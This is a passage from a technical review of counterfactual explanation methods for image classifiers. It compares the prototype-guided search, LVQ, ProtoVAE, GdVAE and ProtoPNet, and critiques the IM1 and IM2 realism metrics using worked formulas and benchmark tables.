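| Latent-CF | 0.133 | 29.7% | 1.38 |

The typicality score measures how common each pixel's brightness is at that position among images of the target class, averaged over all pixels. Because it scores each pixel separately, an image can score well even if its pixels don't form a digit. The last three methods also have similar typicality scores. The prototype search changed the fewest pixels, but some of its changes were stray marks near the border. Its long running time partly comes from the test setup, because Latent-CF could use automatic gradients, while the prototype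 search was treated as a black-box method and could not.

*LeapFactual* (2025) tested a gradient search in the latent space of a variational autoencoder on Morpho-MNIST, a modified version of MNIST. The search came last of three methods both in reaching the target class and in preserving the original's shape. The gradient faded, and searches stalled before they reached the target class. A prototype term should help, since its pull depends on the distance to the prototype and not on the classifier's gradient.

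### The prototype search as a baseline

Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, tested five methods on 163 MNIST digits, 41 of which the classifier had misclassified. The prototype search found no counterfactual for 20 digits and had the worst IM1, at 1.28. It also came last on substitutability, which measures how well a nearest-neighbour classifier recognises real digits when trained only on the counterfactuals. Three of the other methods generated their images with a generative adversarial network, which probably helped them. But the pertinent-negative method of Dhurandhar and colleagues, which does not use one, also beat the prototype search on both measures, although it failed on 25 images.

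*CounteRGAN* (2020) compared methods for turning each of the 10,000 MNIST test digits into a 4. The prototype search raised the predicted probability of a 4 noticeably less than the other methods. This is unsurprising, since its prediction loss has no target class.

*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Costabello and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that uses no autoencoder. The paper distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in a classifier's predictions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training images, so it should be high for unrealistic pictures. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, as with a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. The method averages the predictions of 50 networks, and the average approaches 100% only if nearly all of them assign a high probability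 to the same class. Raising the average probability of the target class therefore lowers both kinds of uncertainty. The search repeatedly takes the pixel with the largest gradient and changes it by 0.2, until the average probability reaches 99%.

This procedure adapts an adversarial attack, and the paper includes the original attack for comparison. On MNIST, the new method had an IM1 of 0.98, compared with 1.11 for the attack and 1.12 for the prototype search. The prototype search made the largest changes, with absolute shifts totaling 47.7, compared with 38.3 for the new method and 14.4 for the attack. By these figures, the prototype search changed the image more than three times as much as the attack without making it more realistic.

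Schut and colleagues made two choices that put prototype guidance at a disadvantage. They used $K = 1$, so the prototype was the code of the single nearest image, which probably lay close to the class boundary. They also assigned a target class to each query, whereas the original experiments accepted any new class. Neither choice can explain their result on the breast tumour measurements, because that dataset has only two classes and the original paper also used single real examples as prototypes for it. Their IM1 there was 2.81, about three times the original figure, and they could not reproduce the original figure even with a test set of the same size.

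Their own method depends heavily on the 50 networks. When Altmeyer and colleagues applied it to a single ordinary network, it produced an adversarial-looking 7. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the idea with a search that reduces epistemic uncertainty from the start, but aleatoric uncertainty only once the target class has reached a probability of 0.5.

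Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the prototype search on photographs as well as digits. For the photographs, they used 64-by-64-pixel portraits from CelebA-HQ and tried to flip the classifier's label for whether the person was wearing make-up. The prototype search flipped the label in 81% of cases, compared with 96% for a plain gradient search in the style of Wachter and colleagues. They then ran the successful counterfactuals through an "oracle", a second network with the same design but different starting weights. It gave the new label to only 33% of the prototype images, compared with 83% of those from the plain search. On MNIST the figures were 38% and 73%.

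Some of this gap may come from when each search stops. The prototype search keeps the smallest change that flips the label, so its images lie just across one network's decision boundary, and a second network will often classify them differently. The plain search aims for a chosen probability and can move further past the boundary. Still, the prototype images had changed more than twice as much as the plain search's images by the paper's combined distance, and people could not easily tell which digit they were meant to show.

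### What people draw

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 computer science students to make counterfactuals for 50 digits that a classifier had mislabelled. The students were told the correct label and edited each image so that the classifier would get it right. Half were told to make the smallest possible changes. Even this half changed the images more than the prototype search did, and the edited digits were closer to prototypes of the correct class than the counterfactuals from any of the four automatic methods. In a pilot, five people edited quick sketches of objects. They added rotor blades to a helicopter that the classifier had labelled a mushroom, while the automatic methods altered scattered pixels.

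The study supports the idea behind prototype guidance better than it supports the method. People do seem to edit images towards a typical member of the class, but the method's search stops long before reaching one. The comparison somewhat overstates this difference, because Delaney and colleagues averaged all participants' edits of each image before scoring them, and an average drawing is likely to be more typical than most of the individual drawings.

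The table gives the IM1 scores from the four MNIST studies that report them.

| Test | Prototype search | Simple comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny and Keane | 1.28 | 0.91 (minimal edit through a generator) | 0.72 (their own method) |
| Schut and colleagues | 1.12 | 1.11 (adversarial attack) | 0.98 (their own method) |
| Hvilshøj and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.99 (plain gradient search) | 0.88 (invertible network) |
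| Delaney and colleagues | 1.01 | 1.01 (plain gradient search) | 0.98 (people) |

The prototype search does not score better than the simple comparison method in any of these tests, although it clearly did in the original experiment. Scores in different rows are hard to compare, however, as are other measures. The prototype search has a substitutability of 35% in Kenny and Keane's test and 49% in that of Delaney and colleagues. These figures are relative to classifiers with 97% and 76% accuracy, so classifiers trained on the counterfactuals recognised about 34% and 37% of real digits, respectively. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, was a response to studies using different data splits, classifiers and metrics.

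### What IM1 and IM2 respond to

IM1 divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by that of one trained on the source class. It is informative only if each autoencoder reconstructs the other class poorly. Schut and colleagues built their autoencoders to the original design, which compresses digits as mildly as the prototype search's encoder does. An autoencoder trained only on 3s can probably reconstruct much of a 5, which would keep the ratio near 1 whatever the image shows. This may be why digits edited by people scored 0.98 and barely visible edits scored 1.01.

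The problem should be worse for faces. Suppose hair, skin and background add 100 units of error under both autoencoders. If a counterfactual has perfect make-up, the lips might add 2 units under the autoencoder trained on faces with make-up and 5 under the other, giving a score of 102/105, or 0.97. If the face still has no make-up, the two lip errors swap and the score is 105/102, or 1.03. On the CelebA-HQ portraits, Hvilshøj and colleagues found scores in this range, but in the wrong order: 0.98 for the plain search, 0.99 for the prototype search and 1.03 for the method with the most realistic images.

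IM1 passes some tests. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that on MNIST it ranked the realistic method first on average, even after they rescaled the brightness values or retrained the autoencoders. Schut and colleagues found that it separated real digits of the target class from random images in EMNIST, which also includes handwritten letters. It is less reliable for single images. When two methods turned a 1 into a 7 and a 0 of equal visual quality, the 7 scored twice as well, perhaps because it has fewer white pixels where errors can occur.

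IM2, which compares the outputs of the target-class autoencoder and a general one, failed the EMNIST test. It also gave an almost black image a better score than a legible 8, presumably because both autoencoders can reproduce black easily. IM2 also depends on the brightness scale, because it divides by the sum of the absolute pixel values. For a digit whose white strokes fill an eighth of its 784 pixels, that sum is 98 on a scale from 0 to 1, where black counts as zero, but 392 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, where black and white both count as 0.5. The same disagreement between the autoencoders then gives a score a quarter as large, and lower scores are better. In the experiments of Hvilshøj and colleagues, changing the scale in this way improved the prototype search's IM2 from 0.0194 to 0.0053. Anyone who compared the second figure with the realistic method's 0.0147 on the 0-to-1 scale would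 wrongly conclude that the prototype search scored better.

Hvilshøj and colleagues propose the oracle test as a remedy, along with a label variation score, which measures how much a change affects classifiers trained on other labels. For example, adding make-up should affect a lipstick classifier but not a smile classifier. The prototype search's changes had little effect on any label, including make-up, which suggests that they mattered mainly to the network being explained. However, counterfactuals score well on both measures only when other networks recognise the changes. If a classifier relies on a quirk that other networks lack, a counterfactual that faithfully shows the quirk will fail the test.

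### Classes with more than one cluster

An average code represents a class well only if the class's codes form one compact cluster, and in many classes they don't. Some people write a 1 as a bare stroke and others add a flag and a base, and photographs of dogs show some standing and some lying down.

Suppose each code has two numbers, the first for the size of the serifs and the second for whatever separates a 1 from a 7. 1s without serifs lie at (0, 0) and 1s with serifs at (6, 0), in equal numbers. Their average is (3, 0), where there are no real images, and a decoder might turn that code into a 1 with faint, partial serifs. Now take a 7 at (6, 3). The shortest route to a real 1 is straight down to (6, 0). Guiding the search toward the average moves it left as much as down, so the counterfactual would also lose part of its serifs, and a reader might conclude that serifs affect the classifier's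 decision.

Averaging only the $K$ nearest members avoids this. With $K = 5$, all five neighbours of the 7 have serifs, so the prototype is (6, 0) and the pull is straight down. But this works only if there are enough neighbours of the right kind. If the sample contained only five 1s with serifs and $K$ were 20, the other fifteen neighbours would be bare and the prototype would be (1.5, 0), further from the right place than before. A query halfway between the clusters, at (3, 3), could also draw neighbours from both. Separate clusters may also partly explain why averaging whole classes worsened realism in the original experiments.

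The k-d tree variant avoids averaging by using a single real image, but that image may be atypical and near the boundary. Another option is to keep several prototypes for each class. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) notes that prototype-based classifiers commonly allow this.

### Explaining the classifier or describing the class

Even a well-placed prototype may reflect the class more than the classifier. *Looking in the mirror* criticises methods that use additional encoders for neglecting the classifier's own feature space, and the prototype search measures distance in the latent space of such an encoder. The classifier still has some influence, though, because its predicted labels, not the true ones, determine which images can enter a prototype.

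The reply is correct, and the effect may be stronger than it seems. If the query is a 5, the most similar images that the classifier labels 3 may well be misclassified 5s. With a small $K$, these could dominate the prototype. The counterfactual would then look like an ordinary 5, which is unrealistic for a 3 but faithful to the classifier.

But the labels select whole images without indicating which features determined the label. In FakeMNIST, a dataset that Hvilshøj and colleagues used, the labels are random with respect to the digits and depend only on a row of ten pixels in the top left corner. Each class therefore contains all ten digits, and a faithful counterfactual should change the corner and leave the digit alone. A method based on an invertible network did so. The prototype search altered the digits as well, and changed the images about seven times as much. This is to be expected,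 since even a query's nearest neighbours in the target class differ from it in slant and thickness, and the prototype term counts those differences along with the ones in the corner. The plain gradient search also disturbed the digits, so the prototype is not the only cause, but it changed the images only a quarter as much as the prototype search did.

Altmeyer and colleagues propose a more direct measure of faithfulness: the distance between a counterfactual and images generated from the classifier itself. They generate these images by starting from noise and following the gradient of the target class's score with small random steps. They did not test the prototype search. For a simple MNIST network, their own method was the most faithful of the five they compared, but only slightly, with scores ranging from 0.243 to 0.248. It also produced the least realistic images.

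Kenny and Keane's method, PIECE, also relies on the idea of a typical class member, but defines it using the classifier's internal features. For each feature in the network's last hidden layer, it models the distribution of values among images the classifier assigns to the target class. If the query's value would have a probability below 5% in that class, PIECE replaces it with the expected value, but only where the classifier's weights indicate that the change will favour the target class. Labels alone don't provide this information. PIECE still needs a generative adversarial network trained on the same data to turn the new features back into an image.

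## Classifiers that decide by class prototypes: the GdVAE

Van Looveren and Klaise build their prototypes after training, and the classifier never uses them. Other classifiers store prototypes from the start and label an image by comparing it with them. These prototypes determine the boundaries between classes, so one can often compute the nearest point across a boundary instead of searching for it in small steps.

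### Learning vector quantisation

The simplest classifier of this kind is learning vector quantisation (LVQ). Training places a few labelled prototypes among the data, and a new point gets the label of the prototype nearest to it. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*, turned this rule into a way of computing counterfactuals. The nearest prototype to a valid counterfactual $x'$ must belong to the target class. They therefore take one prototype $p_i$ of that class and solve

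$$\min_{x'}\;\theta(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',p_i)\le d(x',p_j)-\epsilon$$

for every prototype $p_j$ of another class. Here $\theta$ measures the distance from the query $x$, $d$ is the distance the classifier uses, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. They repeat this for each prototype of the target class and keep the result closest to the query. A solution always exists, because $p_i$ itself meets the conditions. There is also no weight like $\lambda$ to tune, since the label is now a condition and not a term in a sum.

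With squared Euclidean distance, $|x'|^2$ appears on both sides of each condition and cancels:

$$2\,x'\cdot(p_j-p_i)\le |p_j|^2-|p_i|^2-\epsilon$$

The remaining terms are linear in $x'$, so the boundary between two prototypes is flat. Under such conditions, minimising the sum of absolute changes is a linear program and minimising the squared distance is a convex quadratic program, both of which standard software solves efficiently. The same holds if all prototypes share one learned matrix that weights the features. If each prototype has its own matrix, the squares no longer cancel and the boundary is curved. The problem is then generally non-convex, and Artelt and Hammer use a heuristic that starts at the target prototype and improves on it.

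They compared their programs with two general-purpose search methods on three datasets. For handwritten digits and plain LVQ, the mean sum of absolute changes was 3.99 with their programs, against 6.51 and 6.53 with the searches. Their programs were 1.5 to 158 times faster across all tests. For models with a separate matrix per prototype, the searches sometimes found no counterfactual.

However, Artelt and Hammer had first compressed each of these digit images to 10 numbers, because in the original space a tiny change was enough to flip the label. Such changes are adversarial examples, and an exact solver does not avoid them. If anything, it finds them more reliably, because it returns the smallest change that flips the label.

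Their third dataset shows a related problem. The model classified houses by whether they cost at least $160,000, and the query was a house above that price with 1,120 square feet on the first floor and 468 on the second. The nearest house classified as cheaper had 366 square feet on the first floor and 1,824 on the second. Artelt and Hammer then required that the second floor be no larger than the first, and got a house with 1,454 square feet on each. Someone could build that house, but the model classifies it as cheaper than the original even though both floors are bigger.

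### Prototypes that a decoder can draw

For images, it makes more sense to put the prototypes in a latent space, where a small step is more likely to change something visible. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki et al., 2022) does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder returns a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the decoder works from a code drawn at random using those values. Training also penalises codes that stray from a chosen distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell curve). As a result, codes between those of the training images tend to decode into sensible images too.

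Earlier prototype networks, such as those that compare parts of images, mostly display a prototype by showing the closest training image or patch. ProtoVAE can decode the prototype itself. It measures how similar the code $z$ of an image is to each prototype $\phi$ with

$$\log\frac{|z-\phi|^2+1}{|z-\phi|^2+\epsilon}$$

which is large close to the prototype and almost zero far away. A linear layer then combines these similarities into class scores. The training objective has one term for classification errors and one for reconstruction and for keeping codes near the prototypes of their own class. A third keeps a class's prototypes from collapsing into a single point.

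On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ProtoVAE labelled 84.6% of test images correctly, against 83.9% for an ordinary network with the same encoder. Its CIFAR-10 prototypes are blurry, and Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can only be as good as the decoder. Some of ProtoVAE's prototypes for the digit 2 have a flat base and others a rounded one. Gautam and colleagues also decode the points on a line from a 2 prototype to a 7 prototype, which shows how the classes differ but does not explain the label of any particular image.

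A learned prototype may not look like a member of its class. In *ProtoGMVAE*, Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026) trained ProtoVAE to tell odd digits from even ones with 20 prototypes. A few prototypes were the nearest ones for most test images, and most of the 20 decoded into abstract shapes. In their own model, the prototypes are the centres of a mixture of Gaussians that fits the codes of the whole dataset. On pictures of clothing, this reduced the mean squared pixel difference between an image and its closest prototype from 0.0076 to 0.0023, while accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.6%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell further, from 84.6% to 82.0%.

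### How the GdVAE assigns a class

*The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses one prototype per class and a classifier simple enough that a formula can give its counterfactuals.

The GdVAE has an encoder, a decoder and a small third network, the prior encoder. The prior encoder receives only a class label $y$ and returns a mean $\mu_y$ and a variance for each number in the code. Together these describe a Gaussian $p(z|y)$, the cloud in which codes of that class should lie, and its mean is the prototype. The classifier applies Bayes' theorem to these clouds:

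$$p(y|z)=\frac{p(z|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(z|y')\,p(y')}$$

where $p(y)$ is the frequency of the class. Statisticians call this Gaussian discriminant analysis. It has no weights of its own, so moving a prototype directly changes the decision.

The encoder takes an image and its class label and returns a distribution $q(z|x,y)$ over codes. The decoder takes a code and a label. A code has 10 numbers for an image of a digit and 64 for a 64×64-pixel portrait.

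Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}^{M1}=-\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|y,z)]+\text{KL}\bigl(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z|y)\bigr)-\log p(y)$$

$$\mathcal{L}^{M2}=-\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|y,z)]+\text{KL}\bigl(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\bigr)-\mathbb{E}[\log p(y|z)]$$

The first term of each loss is the reconstruction error. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. In the first loss, it draws the codes of smiling faces towards the "smiling" prototype. This loss doesn't keep them away from the "not smiling" prototype, so the codes of the two classes could overlap. The last term of the second loss pushes the classes apart by penalising wrong or uncertain classifications, while its KL term keeps all codes near the origin.

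The encoder needs a class label, which a new image doesn't have, so the GdVAE starts with the class frequencies as its guess. It then draws 20 codes. For each one, it picks a class at random according to the guess and encodes the image under that class. The classifier computes class probabilities for each code, and their average becomes the next guess. Haselhoff and colleagues use three rounds of this procedure, which is a form of expectation-maximisation.

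Suppose a smiling face yields codes with a 95% probability of "smiling" when the encoder receives the label "smiling", and 40% when it receives "not smiling". Starting from a guess of 50%, repeated averaging raises the guess to 67.5%, then 77%, then 82%. If the encoder followed the label it received, giving 95% and 5%, the guess would stay at 50%. The loop therefore depends on the image influencing the code more than the label does, and the second loss encourages this.

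Using the loop during training also helps. On MNIST, accuracy was 88.6% when the encoder received the true label throughout training and 96.0% when training ran through the loop. Rescaling the terms of the loss raised accuracy to 99.0%.

Haselhoff and colleagues compared the GdVAE with a black-box network built from the same parts but with a separate classifier. The two models had similar accuracy on MNIST (99.0% for the GdVAE and 99.3% for the black-box network) and the same accuracy, 96.7%, on the gender labels of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. On CIFAR-10, the GdVAE reached 65.1% and the black-box network 69.0%. With ProtoVAE's preprocessing and data augmentation, the GdVAE reached 76.8% on CIFAR-10, about the same as a ProtoVAE restricted to one prototype per class.

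### The counterfactual as a single step

Let $c$ be the source class and $k$ the target class. The log-odds of the source class are the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the target class. They are positive when the source class is more probable and zero on the boundary. For two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the log-odds at a code $z$ are

$$f(z)=-\tfrac12(z-\mu_c)^T\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)+\tfrac12(z-\mu_k)^T\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)+\log\frac{p(c)}{p(k)}$$

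The two terms in $z^T\Sigma^{-1}z$ cancel, just as the squares did in LVQ, and leave a linear function:

$$f(z)=w\cdot z+b,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c-\mu_k)$$

The constant $b$ contains all the terms that do not depend on $z$. The cancellation requires equal covariances, so Haselhoff and colleagues use the same covariance for both classes in their two-class experiments.

A user who wants the source class to have probability $p_c$ asks for log-odds of $\delta=\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$. A step $s$ changes $f$ by $w\cdot s$. Among steps of a given length, the one parallel to $w$ changes $f$ most, so the shortest step that achieves a given change must also be parallel to $w$. Its length follows from the change required, which gives

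$$z^\delta=z+\frac{\delta-f(z)}{|w|^2}\,w$$

The decoder turns $z^\delta$ into the counterfactual image.

In a two-dimensional example, the codes have variance 1 in both directions, the classes are equally common, and the prototypes are $\mu_c=(1,\,1.5)$ and $\mu_k=(-1,\,0.5)$. Then $w=(2,1)$ and $b=-1$. A query with code $(2,1)$ has $f=4$, which gives the source class a probability of about 98%. To reach the boundary, $f$ must fall by 4. Since $|w|^2=5$, the step is $-0.8\,w$ and ends at $(0.4,\,0.2)$. To lower the source-class probability to 5%, $f$ must fall to $\delta$, which is about −2.94, and the step ends at about $(-0.78,\,-0.39)$.

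Haselhoff and colleagues also derive a variant that takes the spread of the codes into account. It measures the step by the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as small if codes vary a lot in that direction anyway. Wachter and colleagues divided by the median absolute deviation for the same reason. The step is then

$$z^\delta=z+\frac{\delta-f(z)}{w^T\Sigma w}\,\Sigma w$$

Because $\Sigma w=\mu_c-\mu_k$, this step always runs parallel to the line between the two prototypes. If $w$ and $b$ are as before but the second number in the code has a variance of 4, the step to the boundary ends at $(1,-1)$. It is longer than the first step in ordinary distance (2.24 against 1.79) but shorter when measured in standard deviations (1.41 against 1.65). If all the variances are equal, the two variants give the same step.

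The third option, called global, moves the code straight towards the prototype of the target class until $f$ reaches the requested value. In the first example, it meets the boundary at about $(0.15,\,0.69)$ instead of $(0.4,\,0.2)$. Part of that movement is perpendicular to $w$ and does not affect the classification. On a portrait, this part might change the hair or the background. The prototype search of Van Looveren and Klaise has the same weakness, and the step along $w$ avoids it.

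All three formulas give exactly the requested log-odds, but only for the code. The user sees a decoded image, and the encoder may assign that image a different code from the one the decoder started with. An additional loss therefore penalises the difference between the two during training:

$$\mathcal{L}^{con}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(q(z|x^\delta)\,\|\,q(z^\delta|x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $x^\delta$ is the decoded counterfactual, and $q(z^\delta|x)$ is the query's code distribution after the step. Even without this loss, requested and actual probabilities on MNIST had a correlation of about 0.9, but the actual ones clustered near 0% and 100%. Giving the loss more weight improved the match but made the images less realistic.

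### Comparison with five other methods

*The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder* compares these steps with five other methods on two tasks: distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, and smiling from unsmiling CelebA portraits. GANalyze learns one direction in latent space for each class. UDID looks for distinct directions of change, originally without labels, and C3LT trains a network to move the codes. ECINN, by Hvilshøj and colleagues, steps along the difference between class averages, measured after training. EBPE trains an image generator to produce a picture for any requested probability.

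Each method made 19 counterfactuals per test image, for requested probabilities from 5% to 95%. Haselhoff and colleagues divided the probability scale into 12 ranges and counted how often the classifier's output for the counterfactual fell in the same range as the requested probability. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network computes for two sets of images. The pixel difference is the mean squared difference from the query, multiplied by 100. Lower values are better for both FID and pixel difference.

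| Method | Digits: right range | Digits: FID | Digits: pixel difference | Faces: right range | Faces: FID | Faces: pixel difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANalyze | 5.5% | 54.9 | 6.33 | 15.2% | 147.4 | 13.47 |
| UDID | 1.2% | 38.9 | 7.44 | 15.8% | 178.2 | 13.73 |
| ECINN | 33.0% | 87.3 | 3.47 | 21.3% | 95.4 | 1.16 |
| EBPE | 44.6% | 108.9 | 25.73 | 41.9% | 191.7 | 1.54 |
| C3LT | 3.6% | 57.1 | 5.83 | 11.8% | 101.5 | 3.97 |
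| GdVAE, shortest step | 42.9% | 91.2 | 4.58 | 25.0% | 85.5 | 0.99 |
| GdVAE, covariance-aware | 44.6% | 89.9 | 4.10 | 25.7% | 85.6 | 0.92 |
| GdVAE, towards prototype | 54.2% | 125.5 | 6.23 | 45.9% | 128.9 | 5.81 |

On faces, the two local GdVAE steps changed the picture least and had the best realism scores. Their lead over ECINN is small compared with the variation between training runs, as expected, since ECINN estimates nearly the same direction from the data. The covariance makes little difference here, and the two local variants produce portraits that look the same. Moving towards the prototype matched the requested probability most often on both tasks, but changed the faces about six times as much as the local steps.

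The GdVAE's digit results are probably better than they look. GANalyze, UDID and C3LT have the lowest FIDs on the digits, but they hardly ever produced the requested probability. Few real digits lie halfway between a 0 and a 1, so an image to which the classifier gives a 50% probability of being either will seldom look real. A method that produces a clear 0 or 1 instead gets a better FID. A method can also score low for the right range and still change the label. The original version of C3LT, which isn't designed to reach a particular probability, changed the label every time.

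Matching the requested probability is also of little use if the images are unrealistic. One setting of UDID reached the right range for 71.5% of the faces, far more often than any method in the table, but its images were incoherent, with an FID of 371, and did not resemble the query.

The comparison is better evidence about how to move within the GdVAE's latent space than about the five methods as originally designed, because all except EBPE used the GdVAE's own encoder and decoder. EBPE was trained for 24 epochs (passes through the data), while its inventors used 300. In a side test with another classifier, extending EBPE's training from 24 to 96 epochs improved its FID from 185 to 120.

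Haselhoff and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of the comparison and tested only their own steps on it, swapping the scores of the predicted class and a chosen target class. The local step changed the label in 89% of cases and the global one in 97%, mainly by adjusting colours and slightly altering shapes. On MNIST with all ten digits, the rates were 99% and 100%. These rates include any change of label, and with more than two classes a step can end in a class other than the target, as can the prototype search.

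### Female prototypes and the smile classifier

The classifier decides by its prototypes, so decoding them might reveal a bias without any counterfactuals. The prototypes of the smile classifier decode into women's faces. Haselhoff and colleagues take this as a possible sign of bias in the classifier or imbalance in the data, and note that the local counterfactuals did not reveal it. When they checked accuracy by gender, it was 89.9% for men and 91.1% for women.

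This is weak evidence, because the accuracy for men varied by 1.4 points between training runs, which is more than the gap. Also, $w$ depends only on the difference between the prototypes, so if both look equally female, whatever makes them look female cancels out and doesn't affect the decision. They could look female simply because the training set has more women. It would be much more worrying if the "smiling" prototype looked female and the "not smiling" prototype looked male.

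### The price of a built-in explanation

A GdVAE explains only its own decisions, so someone who already has a classifier would have to replace it with a GdVAE, which may be less accurate, as it was on CIFAR-10. Training on CelebA took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics card, but each counterfactual then requires only a little arithmetic and one decoder pass.

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, try to keep the existing classifier. They train a VAE with several prototypes per class on the labels that this classifier assigns, then decode points on a straight line from the query's code to each prototype of the target class. In their example, a 5 turns into a 7, and the images are likely to count as 7s from about 70% of the way along the line. They measured results only on tabular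 data, where the existing classifier gave every decoded prototype the intended label. They note that users have to check this each time, because validity depends on how well the training went. Like Van Looveren and Klaise's prototypes, their model uses only the classifier's labels. *Looking in the mirror* instead takes linear steps in the existing classifier's features.

The formula also covers only the last stage of the GdVAE's decision. It describes exactly how the code determines the class, but an ordinary deep network computes the code from the pixels. If a tag in the corner of a portrait influenced the code, the user would find out only if the decoder drew the tag. The decoder is itself a generative model. Its one advantage over a separately trained generator is that it learned together with the classifier and works from the same code. However, it also receives a class label, so some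 of the visible change may come from the label rather than from the step.

The decoder also limits image quality. Haselhoff and colleagues inserted the GdVAE between the encoder and decoder of StyleGAN, a large pre-trained image generator, to edit 1,024-by-1,024-pixel portraits from the FFHQ collection. When they requested a 99% probability of smiling, the example portraits gained a smile and kept their backgrounds. They report no measurements for these images, and the realism comes largely from StyleGAN.

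## Exchanging parts: part-prototype networks and regions copied from real images

The GdVAE represents each class with a single prototype, and its decoder limits how sharp its counterfactuals can be. Other methods avoid the decoder by working with parts of real photographs. Part-prototype networks classify an image by comparing its parts with patches from the training set. Region-swapping methods use an ordinary classifier and copy parts of one image's features into another's until the prediction changes.

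### Scoring an image by its parts

The best-known part-prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That* and tested mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network turns each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell holds a few hundred numbers that describe roughly one region of the picture. Each species has ten prototypes, which are lists of numbers of the same length. ProtoPNet compares each prototype with all 49 cells, using the same similarity formula as ProtoVAE, and keeps the highest value. A high value means that something like the prototype appears somewhere in the picture. The last layer computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of these values.

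Training has three stages. The first trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. It penalises errors, pulls at least one cell of each training image towards a prototype of its own species, and pushes the image's cells away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to a patch of a real photograph. The third adjusts the final layer's weights and shrinks the negative ones towards zero, because negative weights lead to poor explanations such as "it lacks the features of a wren, so it must be a sparrow".

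On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the corresponding ordinary classifier, depending on which convolutional network ProtoPNet used.

### A counterfactual in a score table

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 to a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. The table below rounds these values and adds an invented wing prototype. It uses the weights from the start of training, which are 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

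| Prototype | Similarity | Points for clay-coloured sparrow | Points for Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 4.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | | 5.3 | −1.6 |

If the similarity for the clay-coloured head fell to zero, the clay-coloured sparrow would still beat Brewer's sparrow by 1.3 to 0.4 because of its wing. If the wing were missing too, Brewer's sparrow would win by 1.4 to −0.7. It would also win, by 2.3 to 1.4, if the wing stayed and the two head similarities were swapped.

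In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) suggest using part-prototype networks for counterfactual explanations. A user can ask which prototypes would have had to be present or absent for a different decision. In ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the user can trace the path back from the final label to the comparison where a different result would have led to another label. Nauta and Seifert recommend experiments with such counterfactuals but do not run any.

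The score table gives the change in similarity scores but doesn't show what it would look like in the image. A similarity of 4.0 to the Brewer's head prototype only fixes the distance between one cell and that prototype. Many different cells lie at that distance, and ProtoPNet has no decoder to turn any of them into pixels. The user sees a patch from another bird, photographed from another angle, and has to imagine it on this one. The scores in the table also depend on each other. Both head prototypes probably respond to the same cell, so a change that raises one similarity will often lower the other, and some combinations of scores may not correspond to any image. In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) similarly criticize ProtoPNet for identifying the features that matter but not how to alter them to get another prediction.

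A prototype's similarity score can also fall while the part it represents remains visible in the image. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment in which image compression and imperceptible adversarial noise drastically lowered ProtoPNet's similarity scores. The statement "the clay-coloured head is absent" could therefore be true of the scores for an image in which people still see the head.

### What the patches show

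The counterfactual is useful only if people can tell what each prototype stands for. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype networks, lists meaningful and representative prototypes among the reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) tested this in *FunnyBirds* with computer-generated birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the position of every part is known exactly.

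Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches of test images that ProtoPNet had matched to prototypes. Only 510 touched a part that also appeared in the prototype's patch. About 26% touched none of the bird parts they had defined, and 18.5% covered four or all five. A patch that covers nearly the whole bird will almost always share a part with its prototype, so the figure of 510 probably overstates how well the network matches parts. The birds are much simpler than real ones, but Hesse and colleagues note that a user study led to a similar conclusion about ProtoPNet.

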